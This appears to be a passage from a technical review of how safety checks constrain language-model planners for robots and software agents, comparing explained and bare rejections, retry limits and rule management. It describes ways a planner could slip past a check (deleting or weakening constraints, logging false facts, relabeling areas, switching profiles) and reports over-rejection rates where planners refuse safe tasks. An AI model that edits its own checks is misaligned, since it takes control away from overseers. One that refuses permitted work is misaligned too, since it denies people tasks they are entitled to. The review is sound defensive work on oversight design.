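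One of the EvoPlan runs printed by Nukapotula and colleagues goes wrong in a similar way. The task is to stack coloured blocks. The first plan fails because it has the robot pick up a block while the gripper is already holding another. The second plan avoids this but doesn't reach the goal. The third plan reaches the goal after eight actions, but then again has the robot pick up a block with a full gripper. The fourth plan removes the unnecessary actions and passes.

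The model may not have had the earlier report available. EvoPlan's prompts contain the feedback on the plan being edited, but EvoPlan doesn't describe a running list of past failures. Such a list would help by showing the model every constraint that earlier plans had broken. But a longer list is harder to follow, and the model can still overlook an entry.

It is more dependable to have a program record the failures. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, do this for a simulated Moon rover whose actions are planned by a large general-purpose model. The rover may act on an unverified assumption if the action is reversible, for example by reaching for a spare part where the inventory lists one. If the action fails, the program adds the assumption to a *failure set*. If the planner then proposes another action that relies on the same assumption, the program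 makes the rover check the assumption with a measurement first. The rover therefore acts on each unverified assumption at most once, even if the planner has no record of the failure.

This also lets Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the number of planning rounds, provided that actions work as intended and the sensors confirm their effects. The limit is at least four times the number of facts the rover tracks. The repair missions have 355 facts, so the limit exceeds 1,400 rounds, which is far too many for a useful stopping rule. The proof also assumes a *complete* planner, one that finds a valid plan whenever one exists. A language model isn't guaranteed to do this, so the rover also has a fixed cap on calls to the planner.

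### Choosing a retry limit

*Soteria* governs software agents that handle airline bookings, retail orders and files, rather than robots. A program verifies each proposed plan before the agent calls any tool. If the check fails, the planner receives a diagnosis and can retry up to eight times. In a test on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the planner produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns when it could use a library of ready-made, verified sub-plans for procedures such as cancelling a booking, and in 38 of 60 without the library.

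Retries helped much more in the version with the library. With the library, the first attempt passed in 33 of 68 turns, and retries succeeded in 32 of the other 35. Without it, the first attempt passed in 14 of 60 turns, and retries succeeded in 24 of the other 46. The remaining errors with the library were mostly syntax errors in the plan, which the planner could correct one by one. Without the library, the plans kept breaking the rules because they needed to be redesigned.

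Retries therefore don't work like repeated rolls of a die. If every attempt had the same independent 23.3% chance of passing, nine attempts would leave only

$$(1 - 0.233)^9 \approx 9\%$$

of turns without a verified plan. The actual share was 37%. Some turns were much harder than others, and for those a larger retry budget would probably have bought little. If the same rule keeps appearing in the reports, it may be better to stop early and start a new plan from scratch.

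When the retries run out, *Soteria* goes ahead with the strongest plan it could partly verify. It warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify, and a monitor still blocks any tool call that would break a rule. This is reasonable for a booking system, where a blocked call usually leaves the booking unchanged. It is riskier for a robot, which may be blocked while it is holding a hot pan. Before a robot starts a partly verified plan, the check should at least confirm that the robot can stop safely at every point.

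Limiting retries also limits how long replanning can take. At 50 to 80 seconds per call, eight retries take about 7 to 11 minutes. That delay is acceptable for a robot waiting at its charger, but not for one blocking a corridor.

### Running out of attempts and proving there is no plan

If the loop ends without an admissible plan, the person or program that receives the result needs the reason. The three results below support different conclusions.

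| Result | What it establishes | What to return with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts or time ran out | The planner didn't find a plan | The number of attempts, the constraints broken in each, and the best partial plan |
| No plan exists | No plan in the model reaches the goal under the constraints | A set of conflicting constraints and the assumptions of the model |
| A required action can't become safe in time | The robot can't verify that action's preconditions before the deadline | The action, the missing fact and the missed deadline |

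Adding C3, the ban on entering the bedroom, makes the bathroom task impossible. A language model might still make eight attempts before stopping, and give a different reason each time. A search program can test the five plans that don't repeat rooms and find that each breaks C1, C2 or C3. Plans that repeat rooms can't succeed either, because these rules depend only on which rooms the robot enters and the order in which it first enters them. This proves that the task is impossible, whereas the same conclusion from the language model would be only a guess.

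*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans for software agents that call tools. The program turns the tool descriptions into a planning problem and searches for a solution, starting with the shortest plans. It returns NOPLAN if it has explored every reachable state without finding a plan, but LIMIT if it stops because it has explored 2,048 states. Eleven independent yes-or-no facts are enough to produce $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ states, so a fairly small problem can reach the limit.

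A NOPLAN result proves that the agent can't complete the request, even though the planning model leaves out a lot. For a weather request about Paris and Nice, the model records that coordinates are available but not which city they belong to, so its plan contains one city lookup when the agent needs two. The proof still holds because every allowed sequence of calls that completes the request corresponds to a valid plan in the model.

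A robot could use a floor plan in the same way. A floor plan that leaves out people, locked doors and battery levels allows every route the real building does, and some it doesn't. If no route on it satisfies the rules, no real route can, but a route that does satisfy them may still fail because a door is locked. If the floor plan omits a doorway, the proof that no route exists may also be wrong. Similarly, Shrestha and colleagues say that NOPLAN holds only for the tool catalogue as their program compiled it. They didn't measure how often NOPLAN occurs, so its practical value is still unclear.

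Even a fast classical planner may run out of time before it proves that a problem has no solution. In Nukapotula and colleagues' simulated runs with people in the way, Fast Downward reached its time limit after 45.1 seconds on one such problem. The loop then has to report that time ran out, even though the task was impossible.

A problem may also have no plan only because the robot lacks information. When a robot using EvoPlan must find a backpack whose location is unknown, no complete plan is valid. The system keeps the valid first part of the plan, a tour of the rooms, and the robot follows this route while looking for the backpack. Once the camera detects the backpack, the system adds its location to the problem and plans again. Reporting the task as impossible at the start would have been wrong, even though the initial planning problem had no solution.

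### A certified hold

Huang and colleagues prove something narrower, about a single action. In one of their simulated missions, a power unit at a lunar base has failed and the spare module listed in the inventory is unusable. The working modules are in units that are still switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The rover therefore needs permission from Earth, and a reply takes 308.5 seconds. Earth drops below the horizon 925 seconds after the mission starts, so the rover must send its request within

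$$925 - 308.5 = 616.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

If the planner proposes removing the module, the program calculates the least resource-intensive set of measurements and requests that would settle every unverified precondition before its deadline. If no such set exists, or operators on Earth refuse permission, the rover enters a *certified hold*. The hold specifies the blocked action and includes a proof that no policy requiring verified preconditions for irreversible actions could carry out that action during the rest of the mission. An ordinary halt shows only that the robot has run out of prewritten procedures.

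The proof assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that the rover can measure every other relevant fact without a deadline. It covers only the blocked action, which may not be the only way to finish the mission. The program stops as soon as the planner proposes an irreversible action that can't be verified in time, so if that action is unnecessary, the rover could enter a certified hold while a safe alternative still exists. To rule that out, the system would also have to search for plans that avoid the blocked action.

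The simulation stopped the mission clock while the model was working. On a real mission the clock would keep running, so eight retries of 80 seconds each would take 640 seconds, and the chance to ask Earth would pass before the planner finished.

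## Do reasons lead to better plans than bare rejection?

To test whether a violation report helps, an experimenter should keep the planner, the check and the tasks the same and change only the message that follows a rejection. Few studies do this. The closest is an experiment by Wu and colleagues on VIRF, their system for kitchen robots. The check kept hazardous actions out of the final plans whether or not the planner received reasons, but the planner finished more tasks when it did.

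### The same check with and without reasons

Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested VIRF on 210 tasks in 28 simulated kitchens. The tasks came from SafeAgentBench, a public collection that mixes safe instructions with ones a robot should refuse. Google's Gemini 2.5 did the planning. The full system gave it a diagnostic report after each rejection, while another version gave it only a generic message such as "The plan is invalid". Both versions used the same rules and kitchen descriptions.

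Two of the paper's measures have confusing names. The paper uses "false positive" for an unsafe task that the system fails to reject, although the term usually means a false alarm. Its "false negative" is usually called over-rejection in this field.

| Measure | What it counts | Bare rejection | Explained rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous plans | Final plans with at least one unsafe action | 0% | 0% |
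| Completion | Tasks that meet every goal condition | 63.4% | 77.3% |
| Over-rejection | Safe, achievable tasks that the system refuses | 33.0% | 20.2% |
| Missed refusals | Unsafe tasks for which the system still produces a plan | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Feedback rounds | Average over tasks completed safely | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The full system can have 12.1% missed refusals and no hazardous plans because a missed refusal doesn't have to cause harm. For example, if the instruction is to throw an egg, the planner might submit a plan that only picks the egg up.

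Explanations raised completion by 13.9 percentage points and cut over-rejection by 12.8, and the additional completed tasks are probably mostly ones the planner would have refused after a bare rejection. If both rates are shares of the safe tasks, which fits the paper's other figures, the planner went ahead with 67.0% of the safe tasks after bare rejections and completed 63.4%, or about 95% of those it went ahead with. With explanations, it went ahead with 79.8% and completed 77.3%, or about 97%. The plans it submitted were about equally likely to reach the goal in both cases, and the main difference is that it gave up less often with explanations.

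The same model refused 16.5% of the safe tasks without any check, and bare rejections doubled that share. Giving up is a reasonable guess at the right response when the only feedback is "invalid".

Reasons probably helped, but the benefit could be modest or very large. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these results. If all 210 tasks count towards completion and are independent, a 95% interval for the gain runs from about 5 to 23 percentage points. If only half count, because the rest are unsafe, it runs from about 2 to 26.

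### Was it the reason that helped?

VIRF's report includes a reason and an instruction to try again, and it can also include a suggested correction. If the bare message lacked the instruction to try again, that could explain some of the difference between the two.

Suggested alternatives may matter even more. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) compared full and partial feedback messages, though in text-based games, not on robots. The full message gave the location of the fault, the value the checker had observed and the alternatives it would accept. Over 50 games, with at most four model calls in each, the full message raised success by 44 percentage points for one small model and 42 for another, compared with raw error messages. With only the location and observed value, success stayed close to the raw-error level, so most of the gain came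 from the list of alternatives.

In the bathroom example, the planner would learn from the location and observed value that its first step fails because the robot hasn't visited the living room. It would learn from the list of alternatives that the bedroom is the only new room the robot may enter. A planner can follow that advice without understanding either rule. The models had only 14 and 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make more use of a diagnosis. But the result makes it hard to attribute all of VIRF's gain to its causal explanations.

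Some of VIRF's rules are also very hard to guess. One forbids putting a mug in the microwave, and another forbids putting an egg in a cup. A third covers a simulator quirk that makes slicing fail if the robot is already holding the knife. A planner asked to slice a tomato will pick up a knife, and "The plan is invalid" gives it little reason to suspect that step. A report that names the rule lets the planner fix the plan at once. This advantage would probably be smaller with rules the planner already knew or could work out.

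Wu and colleagues also tested giving the planner the rules in advance. They translated all the rules into English and put them in the prompt, with no check afterwards. The table compares this version with the others.

| Version | Hazardous plans | Completion | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules and no check | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Rules in the prompt, no check | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
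| Check with bare rejection | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| One diagnostic report, then one retry | 0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |
| Check with explained rejection | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The planner that was given the rules completed more tasks than the one whose plans were rejected without any explanation of the rules. It did so without the hand-verified scene description that both versions with a safety check received. It still produced a hazardous plan in about one in 110 tasks, which is too often for a robot that works in a kitchen every day.

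The experiment didn't test a planner that had the rules in its prompt and received bare rejections. Such a planner could often work out which rule it had broken, so an explanation might add much less. LEASH, the system from Zhu and colleagues, uses this setup, and with the better of its two judges the planner safely completed most of the runs that needed a safer method. But LEASH wasn't tested with explanations, so we don't know whether they would have helped the planner safely complete the rest.

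With the rules in the prompt, completion fell from 70.5% to 67.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the planner to reason step by step before answering. They attribute the drop to "cognitive overload", but it amounts to about seven tasks if all 210 count, and fewer otherwise, so it could easily be chance.

### One report against the full loop

Wu and colleagues took a planner that reasons step by step, gave it a diagnostic report from VIRF's checking program on each task it had failed, and let it retry each task once. Its completion rate came within half a point of the full system's. This suggests that what the report contains matters more than the chance to revise a plan several times.

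The test gave the planner an advantage that a working robot wouldn't have. Wu and colleagues knew which tasks had failed, including safe ones that the planner had refused, and sent only those back. In a kitchen, a check can reject a bad plan, but without an answer key it can't identify a mistaken refusal. The single-report version also didn't check the second plan, so although its hazard rate was 0%, nothing would have stopped a hazardous plan.

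The planner must also be able to use the reasons it receives. The full VIRF loop raised the completion rate of Qwen-72B, a weaker model, from 32.0% with step-by-step reasoning alone to 47.6%. It also raised over-rejection from zero to 30.1%, almost as high as Gemini 2.5's rate with bare rejections. The much smaller Qwen-7B completed no tasks with VIRF and refused 97.9% of the safe ones. Wu and colleagues report no bare-rejection results for either model, so it's unclear whether weaker planners gain more or less from an explanation.

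### Results outside the kitchen

The closest thing to an independent replication involves a different kind of planning. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models planned for simulated groups of machines, such as trucks, drones and robot arms. A search program then looked for movements that would carry out each plan within the constraints. If it found none, the full system gave the model the failed constraint and the tasks involved. A "simple feedback" version reported only that an error had occurred, and a third version stopped at the first failed search.

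Each percentage below covers 140 runs, made up of five attempts at each of 28 missions.

| Planner | No replanning after a failed search | Bare error notice | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 63.6% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.1% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 50.0% | 58.6% | 81.4% |

Detailed reports beat bare notices with all three models. The detail added more than 20 points for GPT-5 and Qwen3.7-Plus. It added 11 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the gap between bare notices and no replanning was larger, at 23 points. These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of detail from the effect of replanning, because the version without replanning still received detailed reports on errors found before the search, and the bare version didn't.

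In one mission, detailed reasons help the model find a plan that works. Two trucks must cross a yard within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart, and each travels at 1 m/s. On their direct routes, they reach the point (5, 5) at the same moment. The safety check reports the separation rule and the two movements, so the model sends one truck on a detour of about 37 m, which misses the deadline. After a second report, the model finds two 20 m routes that share a stretch of road at different times and keep the trucks about 7 m apart. With only "an error occurred", the model would have had to guess whether the problem was distance, time or something else.

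In the set of missions built around these trucks, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in none of 20 runs with bare notices and 19 of 20 with detailed reports. This set accounts for 19 of the model's 32 extra successes overall. In two sets of household missions, every model already succeeded in 90 to 100% of runs with bare notices, which left little room for improvement. In a set of earthquake-rescue missions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better with bare notices, at 85% against 75%, but that is a gap of only two runs out of 20. Reasons seem to help most when changing a plan to meet one constraint can break another.

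The experiment differs from a safety check in important ways. Many of the failures occur because a machine physically can't do a task or because two tasks need the same machine. The bare version also withheld the details of syntax errors. The language model writes the formal constraints itself and may revise them, so it could in principle succeed by weakening a rule. To rule that out, Dai and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the result also satisfied the original instruction, which they checked with scripts and by hand.

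Two other studies also support giving reasons, but they address slightly different questions. In *From Semantic Decisions to Feasible Trajectories* (2026), a language model plans parking manoeuvres in narrow spaces. Feedback on failed attempts raised planning success from 79.8% to 94.7% with the same limit on attempts. The comparison version received no feedback, so part of the gain could come from just knowing that an attempt had failed. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) compared plain verdicts with detailed messages while training models to solve planning puzzles. For Llama-3, detailed messages gave an extra 5 points on block stacking, 7 on logistics and 15 on block stacking with disguised names. Those models learned from the messages during training, whereas a robot's planner has to use a report as soon as it arrives.

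Based on these results, a detailed report probably leads to more completed tasks than a bare rejection, at least when the planner doesn't already know the rules. It is less clear why, because these reports often suggest a repair as well as giving the reason for rejection. No published trial appears to have compared the two kinds of rejection on a physical robot, or with one of the strongest models of 2026.

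### Safety depends on the check

Whether a dangerous plan gets through depends on the check and its rules. Wu and colleagues found this when they removed some of VIRF's rules. With only the 92 rules drawn from safety documents, 11.0% of final plans were hazardous, hardly better than the 11.9% with no check. With only a small set of handwritten common-sense rules, 1.0% were hazardous. Giving reasons couldn't make up for a missing rule, because without the rule the check had no violation to explain.

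VIRF's 0% therefore partly reflects how well its rules fit these 210 tasks. About 45% of the benchmark's hazards come from simple actions, mainly throwing, dropping, breaking or dirtying something, and the handwritten rules forbid those actions outright. Wu and colleagues describe the rules as general and not fitted to the benchmark, but one rule, about a tomato in a running coffee machine, looks like a response to a particular task. The team also corrected the benchmark's labels, for example by marking whole potatoes in a microwave as unsafe because they can burst.

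The check also had unusually accurate scene descriptions, because an expert corrected them before the main test. The automatic camera system scored only 76.3% for accuracy in a separate trial. Even with corrected scenes, 1.3% of the plans from Qwen-72B were hazardous, presumably because the check missed them.

Rodríguez and Sánchez's *SafeTap*, a paper for the KR 2026 conference on knowledge representation, separates safety from explanation more sharply. Their system uses a shield to control a simulated four-legged robot. One language model writes plans as English instructions, such as "Climb the slope cautiously". Another translates each instruction into 17 bits that specify the robot's foot contacts, gait, speed, turning and posture. Twenty more bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and any disturbance.

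The shield enforces rules in temporal logic over these values. One of them is

$$G(\text{terrain} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \leq 3).$$

If the planner commands speed 5 on slippery ground, the shield substitutes an allowed command. A program builds the shield before the robot moves, treating the surroundings as an opponent that can choose any conditions within stated limits. The number of cases is finite because 17 bits allow only $2^{17}$ commands and 20 bits only $2^{20}$ sets of conditions. While the robot walks, the shield looks up its response in a precomputed table.

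Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 random scenarios of 20 simulated seconds on each of four robot types. Without a shield, the planner caused 560 violations when it received no explanations of corrections and 356 when it did, a drop of 36%. With the shield, it caused none, with or without explanations. They don't specify how a robot without a shield received explanations of a shield's corrections.

The experiment doesn't measure whether the robot finished a task, so it is hard to judge how much the shield hinders the robot's work. In a separate test with vague or playful commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield cut the average speed from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale that runs to 15. That slowdown may or may not make a robot arrive too late.

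The safety chip's 2023 trials used an earlier generation of planners, but they show what happens when the rules are wrong. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Success below means reaching the goal, and safety means never breaking a constraint.

| Version | Room tasks: success | Room tasks: safety | Object tasks: success | Object tasks: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
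| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety chip, unverified formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, expert-verified formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With unverified formulas, the chip sometimes enforced a mistranslated rule, and success on the room tasks fell to 76%. An explanation can't help much in those cases, because the plan has to satisfy the wrong rule.

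Yang and colleagues also tested the chip on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, with two tasks and up to ten constraints. With verified formulas, the chip again had a 98% success rate and a 100% safety rate. With the constraints only in the prompt, the planner had the same success rate but a safety rate of 34%, which fell to zero with more than five constraints. The test didn't include a bare-rejection version, so the 98% success rate could come from the explanations or just from the chance to try again.

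None of these experiments gives a safety reason to prefer explained rejection over bare rejection when the same check blocks the same plans. Explanations can still reduce how often a planner submits unsafe plans, which matters if the check sometimes misses a violation.

### Do reasons save attempts?

The clearest evidence on repeated mistakes comes from longer runs of SafeTap, each with 10,000 control steps. After the shield corrects a command, a third language model uses the rule, the relevant conditions and the difference between the original and corrected commands to write an explanation for the planner. The explanation might be that the robot is trotting instead of galloping because the ground is slippery.

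| Simulated robot | Repeated unsafe proposals, no explanation | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 29 | 11 |
| Research | 37 | 15 |
| Heavy payload | 44 | 19 |
| Rough terrain | 58 | 24 |
| Average | 42 | 17 |

The reduction was similar for all four robots, between 57% and 62%. But Rodríguez and Sánchez didn't test a version that told the planner the shield had changed its command without telling it why. A plain notice, such as "the shield replaced gallop with trot", might have prevented many of the same repeats. The experiment shows that telling the planner about corrections helps, but it can't isolate the effect of giving the reason.

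The reported timings also raise doubts about how the loop ran. *SafeTap* reports that its translation model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took an average of 3.58 milliseconds to turn an instruction into bits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs on remote servers and normally takes at least several hundred milliseconds to answer. Light in an optical fibre travels only about 700 km in 3.58 milliseconds, so the server would have to be within 350 km even if the model answered instantly. The program may have reused stored translations or timed only part of the process, but the paper describes neither.

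The figure also leaves out the planning and explaining models, although the design has the planner issue an instruction at every step, 50 times a second. In the version with a human operator, the operator would have to issue instructions at the same rate. These problems don't weaken the shield's guarantee, which doesn't depend on the language models, but they make it unclear how often the planner received an explanation, and so how to interpret the fall from 42 to 17.

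VIRF's averages of 1.3 feedback rounds with bare rejections and 1.1 with explanations are hard to interpret too. Even without a check, only 11.9% of the planner's final plans were hazardous, so many first plans probably needed no safety correction. Averages above one would make sense if the paper counts the first check as a round or leaves out tasks that passed at once. The averages also cover only tasks the planner completed. They exclude any it gave up on after several bare rejections, so they may understate how many attempts explanations save.

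The time figures don't show clearly whether reasons help. VIRF's table gives the time needed to check one plan as 40.5 seconds with bare rejection and 25.5 with explained rejection. But it also lists times for versions without a check, so the measure probably includes more than checking. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, successful runs took longer with detailed reports than with bare notices for GPT-5 (314 seconds against 263) and Qwen3.7-Plus (557 against 525), but were slightly shorter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (274 against 290). Detailed reports may have led to success on harder missions, which take longer anyway.

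The evidence that reasons reduce the number of attempts is therefore weaker than the evidence that they help planners complete more tasks. In theory, a planner without reasons might try hundreds of inadmissible plans before finding a good one. In VIRF, the planner could refuse the task instead, and when it received only bare rejections, it refused a third of the safe tasks.

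## How are the constraints kept fixed while the plan changes?

After a rejection, the quickest way to get a plan approved may be to change the constraints. In the bathroom example, C2 requires the robot to enter the bedroom before the living room. If the planner could delete C2, it could skip the bedroom and still pass the check. The loop must therefore also keep the constraint set fixed from round to round, while the plan and the known facts may change.

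If $\pi_i$ is the plan in round $i$ and $F_i$ is the set of facts available to the check at that point, the verdict is

$$V_i = \operatorname{Check}(\pi_i, F_i, K).$$

The constraint set $K$ is the same in every round, so it has no index. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system for supervising agents that operate devices, also keeps its constraints fixed, so the conditions on an action still apply after the agent revises its proposal. The limit of one rejection per constraint also depends on a fixed $K$, because a planner can't finish working through a list of rules that keeps growing.

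### Four conditions

Keeping $K$ fixed takes four things:

- The planner cannot write to the constraint set.
- Every action passes through the check.
- The check records which version of the constraint set it used.
- Only an authorised person changes the set, and only outside the task.

A language-model planner often has a copy of the rules in its prompt. If the check works from its own copy, its verdict isn't affected when the planner misreads the rules or is told to ignore them. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, compiles its contract from human-written templates before planning starts. The contract combines the conditions from every template that matches a hazard in the command. The planner can't edit the contract, but a language model lists the hazards used to build it. For example, if that model misses that the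 coffee in a command is hot, no template about hot liquids will match, and the contract will lack a rule it needs.

A protected rule is useless if the robot also takes commands from somewhere else. In the design by Qin and colleagues, the robot accepts commands only from the checking layer, and they prove that no request can bypass it. The proof is short because the conclusion is almost part of the design. A request can reach the robot only through that channel, where it must pass two tests. On a physical robot, someone would still have to confirm that there is no second channel, such as a maintenance port. The decision logs from the paper's simulations contained no bypasses, but the check itself still let some unauthorised actions through.

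*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has a stronger theorem. Under its assumptions, the safety condition holds in the world from the start of a contract until it closes, for every agent and every sequence of requests. One assumption, *isolation*, is that any effect an agent can cause by calling routines also occurs in a set of reference runs. Designers can then study the routines in those runs and apply the results to any agent. If an agent could alter a routine, the reference runs would no longer describe what the routine does, and the proof would not apply.

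If a plan fails at 10:00 but passes at 10:05, a reviewer can see what changed if each verdict lists the plan, the facts and the version of the constraint set. The check should also compare the version in the approval with the current version again just before the robot moves, because a plan approved under version 7 may not satisfy version 8.

The record should include any setting that determines which rules apply. Qin and colleagues use different profiles for simulations, physical robots and spaces shared with people. The simulation profile has looser force limits and doesn't require human approval. Anything that can switch the profile from "shared with people" to "simulation" can relax the rules without editing them, so the setting needs the same protection as the rules.

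### When new facts change the verdict

Suppose the check blocks "walk to living room" because the robot hasn't been to the bedroom. The robot then visits the bedroom, the planner proposes the living room again, and the check correctly approves it under the same rules. But if the planner could write "bedroom visited" in the log, it would get the same approval without the robot going there. So the log needs protection as well as the rules.

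Huang and colleagues protect it strictly in their simulated Moon rover. The program that controls irreversible actions keeps a list of facts, each marked true, false or unknown. It begins with trusted information, such as the surveyed positions of equipment, and only two things can update it: a measurement, or physical evidence about the effect of an action the rover has performed. If $e$ is an intended effect of an action, its new value is

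$$\kappa(e) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if the evidence confirms } e, \\ \text{false} & \text{if the evidence refutes } e, \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if the evidence is inconclusive.} \end{cases}$$

The third case can erase information the program had already recorded. If the rover puts down a module where its camera can't see, the program marks the result as unknown, and the rover must check again before taking any irreversible action that depends on that result.

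This list never includes the planner's own claims or entries from the inventory. The planner receives the inventory entries only as assumptions.

In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate observations, this system executed no hazardous actions. A rule that let the rover act on unverified assumptions led to a hazardous action in 7% of the trials. The guarantee holds for any planner, even if every inventory entry is false, as long as the measurements are correct.

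Some facts come from people instead of sensors, and changing one can amount to changing a rule. The hospital robot described by Lignos and colleagues couldn't deliver meals because it was banned from public rooms and the central hall counted as one. If someone relabels the hall as part of the ward, the ban stays the same, but the robot may now drive through. The new label might correct a mistake or get around the rule. Either way, relabeling should require the same authority as editing the rule. The robot's position, which comes from sensors, has to update constantly without anyone's approval.

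### Which earlier verdicts survive a change

Sooner or later, an authorised person will change the constraint set. Some earlier verdicts remain valid after that, and others need another check.

Let $\operatorname{Adm}(K)$ be the set of plans that satisfy every constraint in $K$, given the same facts. Adding constraints can only shrink this set:

$$K \subseteq K' \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Adm}(K') \subseteq \operatorname{Adm}(K).$$

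Five plans reach the bathroom without repeating a room. Three of them satisfy C1, which requires the robot to visit the living room before the bathroom. Adding C2 leaves one plan, and adding C3, which bans the bedroom, leaves none. The same logic applies to proofs that no plan exists.

| Change | Earlier rejections | Earlier approvals | Earlier proofs that no plan exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Still valid | Check against the new constraint | Still valid |
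| Remove a constraint | Recheck those that cited only this constraint | Still valid | Recheck if the proof used this constraint |

Removing a constraint doesn't automatically approve the plans it blocked. For example, the report on "walk to bathroom, walk to living room" may cite only C1, but the plan also breaks C2, so it stays inadmissible after someone removes C1. The planner can resubmit the plan, but the check has to test it again in full.

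Editing a constraint amounts to removing the old version and adding the new one, so in general both rows apply. An edit that can only rule out more plans, such as raising a minimum distance from 1.25 m to 1.5 m, works like an addition. Adding the sentence "C2 does not apply during a fire" counts as a removal because it permits more plans, even though it makes the list of rules longer.

Rule changes should normally wait until the robot finishes its task, because a rule added partway through can make the task impossible. Suppose a robot is carrying bleach and still has to take a dirty cup to the kitchen when someone adds a rule that it must never enter the kitchen after touching bleach. The robot can no longer both obey the rule and deliver the cup. If the rule had been there from the start, the check could have stopped the robot from picking up the bleach. If a new prohibition is urgent, the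 robot should first reach a state where it can safely stop. The check can then load the new rules, and the planner can replan from that state.

### Learning rules from failed runs

One good reason to let the rules change more freely is that nobody can write them all in advance. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) combines expert-written safety rules with rules learned by a language model. One model plans, and another, called the *critic*, reviews completed runs and proposes new rules in temporal logic. In one household simulator, for example, the robot can't soak an object until the object is in the sink. If the robot tries to soak it too early, the critic can turn the error message into a rule, so that the check blocks the same mistake next time.

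Many of the learned rules are about efficiency. One, from the video game Minecraft, is

$$G(\text{has wooden pickaxe} \rightarrow X\,\neg\,\text{craft wooden pickaxe}),$$

which stops the agent from making a second pickaxe while it has one. People can read such a rule and trace it to the run that prompted it, which would be much harder if the critic had retrained the planner.

With the critic, the planner completed 72 of 100 simulated household tasks instead of 47. The critic worked on the failed tasks for up to two rounds, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

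The system also removes a rule if the planner tries to break it too often. This makes sense for the pickaxe, because repeated attempts may mean that the rule is stopping the agent from doing something useful. Removing a safety rule this way would be dangerous, because a planner could get the robot into the kitchen with bleach by repeating the attempt enough times. Gokhale and colleagues describe the removal threshold as applying to constraints in general. They intend expert safety rules to be separate from learned ones, but they tested the critic only with learned rules, so the results don't show whether the safety rules would stay in place.

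A stricter version could store safety rules and efficiency rules separately. The critic could add and remove efficiency rules freely, but a person would have to approve any safety rule it proposed. The planner would still benefit from what the critic learned, and repeated attempts could not remove a safety rule.

### Choosing which rules apply

A system with a large library of rules needs some way to pick the relevant ones, because a rule about liquids near electronics has no bearing on a table without electronics. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* calls its library the *Constraint Space*. A small model selects rules for the current task and scene, and the planner writes a plan using them. An *inspector*, a model that can also interpret images, then passes or fails the plan. If the plan fails, the inspector revises the selection and the planner tries again.

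The first selection of rules is often poor. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, with a library of 93 rules, the selector found only 37.5% of the rules that applied and chose exactly the right set in four cases. Freezing that selection for the whole task would leave out most of the rules that apply, which is a strong reason to let the inspector add rules. The best of the three inspectors tested recovered 98.1% of the missing rules, and 97.7% of its decisions to pass or fail a plan were correct.

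The case for letting the inspector remove rules is weaker, because the next inspection uses the revised selection and a plan could pass only because the rule it broke is gone. The best inspector's full correction, which includes a proposed plan as well as the rules, matched the expected answer in only 67.1% of the failures it recognised, though that figure doesn't show how often it dropped a needed rule. A cautious compromise would let the inspector add rules during a task but not remove any. Every earlier rejection would then stay valid, although an irrelevant rule might occasionally block a good plan.

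Another option is to write the circumstances into each rule and keep all the rules in force. The rule about liquids would become "if electronics are nearby, keep liquids away from them". The check then determines whether electronics are nearby, so nobody has to select which rules apply. Wu and colleagues do this with their general rules about kitchen hazards. This suits a program that can test every rule, but is less suitable for a language model, which may become less accurate as the list grows.

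The Constraint Space also changes between tasks. When the inspector identifies a rule that the library lacks, another model reviews the correction, and an approved rule joins the library permanently. The reviewer is GPT-5.5, which is also the planner, with different instructions for each job. New library rules can't invalidate an earlier rejection, but approved corrections also serve as training data. If the inspector removes a rule from a selection and the reviewer approves the change, the selector learns not to choose that rule in similar scenes. A mistaken approval can therefore weaken later checks even though the rule is still in the library.

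The training results so far are uneven. The system processed 50 scenes in groups of ten and learned from each group before moving to the next. People judged its final plans safe and complete in 30% of scenes in the first group, 20% in the third and fourth, and 50% in the last. The difference between the first and last groups is two scenes.

### Letting the user decide

People often don't know how strict a constraint should be until they see a plan. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users mark each constraint as *hard*, meaning a plan must never break it, or *soft*, meaning it is a preference. A formal program checks the hard constraints, and a language model rates the plan on the soft ones. Users can then change a constraint's type and ask for a new plan.

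Lee and colleagues tested a system that offered hard and soft constraints with 12 people who planned holidays, weddings or dinner parties. Five of them turned a soft constraint into a hard one after a plan violated it. Users found the system more useful with both types than with hard constraints alone. In a second study, six professionals relied mainly on hard constraints, such as budgets and deadlines, but the checker couldn't verify many of these because its version of temporal logic didn't cover sums of money or lengths of time.

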